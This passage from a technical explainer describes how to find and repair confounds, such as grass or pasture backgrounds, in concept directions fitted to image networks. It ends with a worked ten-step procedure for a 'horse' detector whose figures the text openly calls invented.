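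Hard negatives found by automatic search need checking. Meissen and colleagues got worse descriptions when they used a feature's nearest neighbours as negatives than when they used random pictures. They suspect that real pictures differing only in the concept are rare. They tested descriptions, not fitted directions, but the same problem could affect directions, because a nearest neighbour can easily contain the concept or differ from the positives in several other ways.

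If she can't collect more pictures, she can reweight her existing ones so that pictures with and without grass count equally in each set. For a set of 100 pictures split 90–10, the effective sample size is then 36. With a 99–1 split, it is 4, because a single picture has half the weight. Bender and colleagues note that methods for protecting small groups work poorly when those groups are too small or nobody has identified them.

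Subtraction needs no new concept examples. If **w** is a unit vector for the confound, the repaired direction is

$$\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} - (\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w})\,\mathbf{w}$$

With **v** = (1, 1.6) and grass along (0, 1), this gives (1, 0). If the network's responses to stripes and grass overlap, subtraction also removes part of the effect of stripes, so the result is better suited to detection than to steering.

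The confound direction has to be accurate too. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues subtracted directions fitted on a probe's false positives, which typically made the generated images clearer. At the average cosine of 0.62, the subtraction removes 38% of a direction's squared length, which may include part of the concept. They didn't report the repaired directions' accuracy on swapped backgrounds, which would have been a useful check. Kumar and colleagues found that a probe can give weight to unrelated features, which is another reason to be careful.

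Masks deal with backgrounds without requiring a list of what is in them. But the outline-trained directions tended to favour textures and had the lowest ordinary accuracy. Averaging them with the classifier's directions kept ordinary accuracy at 0.831 and raised accuracy on swapped backgrounds from 0.551 to 0.571. The improvement is small, but it takes little extra work for anyone who already has outlines.

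Someone who controls the network can instead repair it by changing its training images. Xiao and colleagues trained a network on pictures with random backgrounds, which raised its accuracy by 17.3 percentage points on such pictures but lowered it on the originals. For some tasks the loss outweighs the gain, because backgrounds often help identify the object in front of them.

### A worked procedure for "horse"

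Suppose an analyst wants a direction that detects horses in photographs. The numbers below are invented, but the steps apply in the same order to most concepts.

1. She decides what counts. Live horses do, and zebras, toy horses and saddles don't. Manes and legs are part of the concept, so she won't match on them.
2. She looks through both example sets and counts what differs. Pasture appears in 80% of the horse pictures and 15% of the others.
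3. Before fitting anything, she puts aside two test sets. Each has 100 pictures of horses on pasture, 100 of horses elsewhere, 100 of pasture without horses, and 100 with neither. Some of the pastures have cows.
4. She fits a difference of means and a penalised classifier, and chooses the classifier because she only needs detection. It is 89% accurate on ordinary held-out pictures.
5. She scores the first test set by group. Accuracy is 96% for horses on pasture, 52% for horses elsewhere, 60% for pasture alone and 97% for neither. The direction depends heavily on pasture.
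6. She looks at pictures from the top, middle and bottom of the range. Many of the false alarms are cows, which she hadn't thought of as a separate problem.
7. She adds horses on beaches and in streets to the positives, and cows and empty fields to the negatives, until half of each set shows pasture. Then she refits the direction.
8. She repeats the group test on the second set, which played no part in the repair. The four results are now 91%, 84%, 86% and 92%. Accuracy on ordinary held-out pictures has barely moved, from 89% to 90%, so she would have missed the improvement if she had looked only at that.
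9. She tries a test that the repair didn't target, pasting horses onto backgrounds from other horse pictures and onto random ones. A large gap between the two would send her back to step 6 to look for another confound.
10. She publishes the direction with a description of its negatives and the accuracy for each group. If a colleague later wants to use it for steering, he should fit a difference of means on the balanced sets and measure the side effects first.
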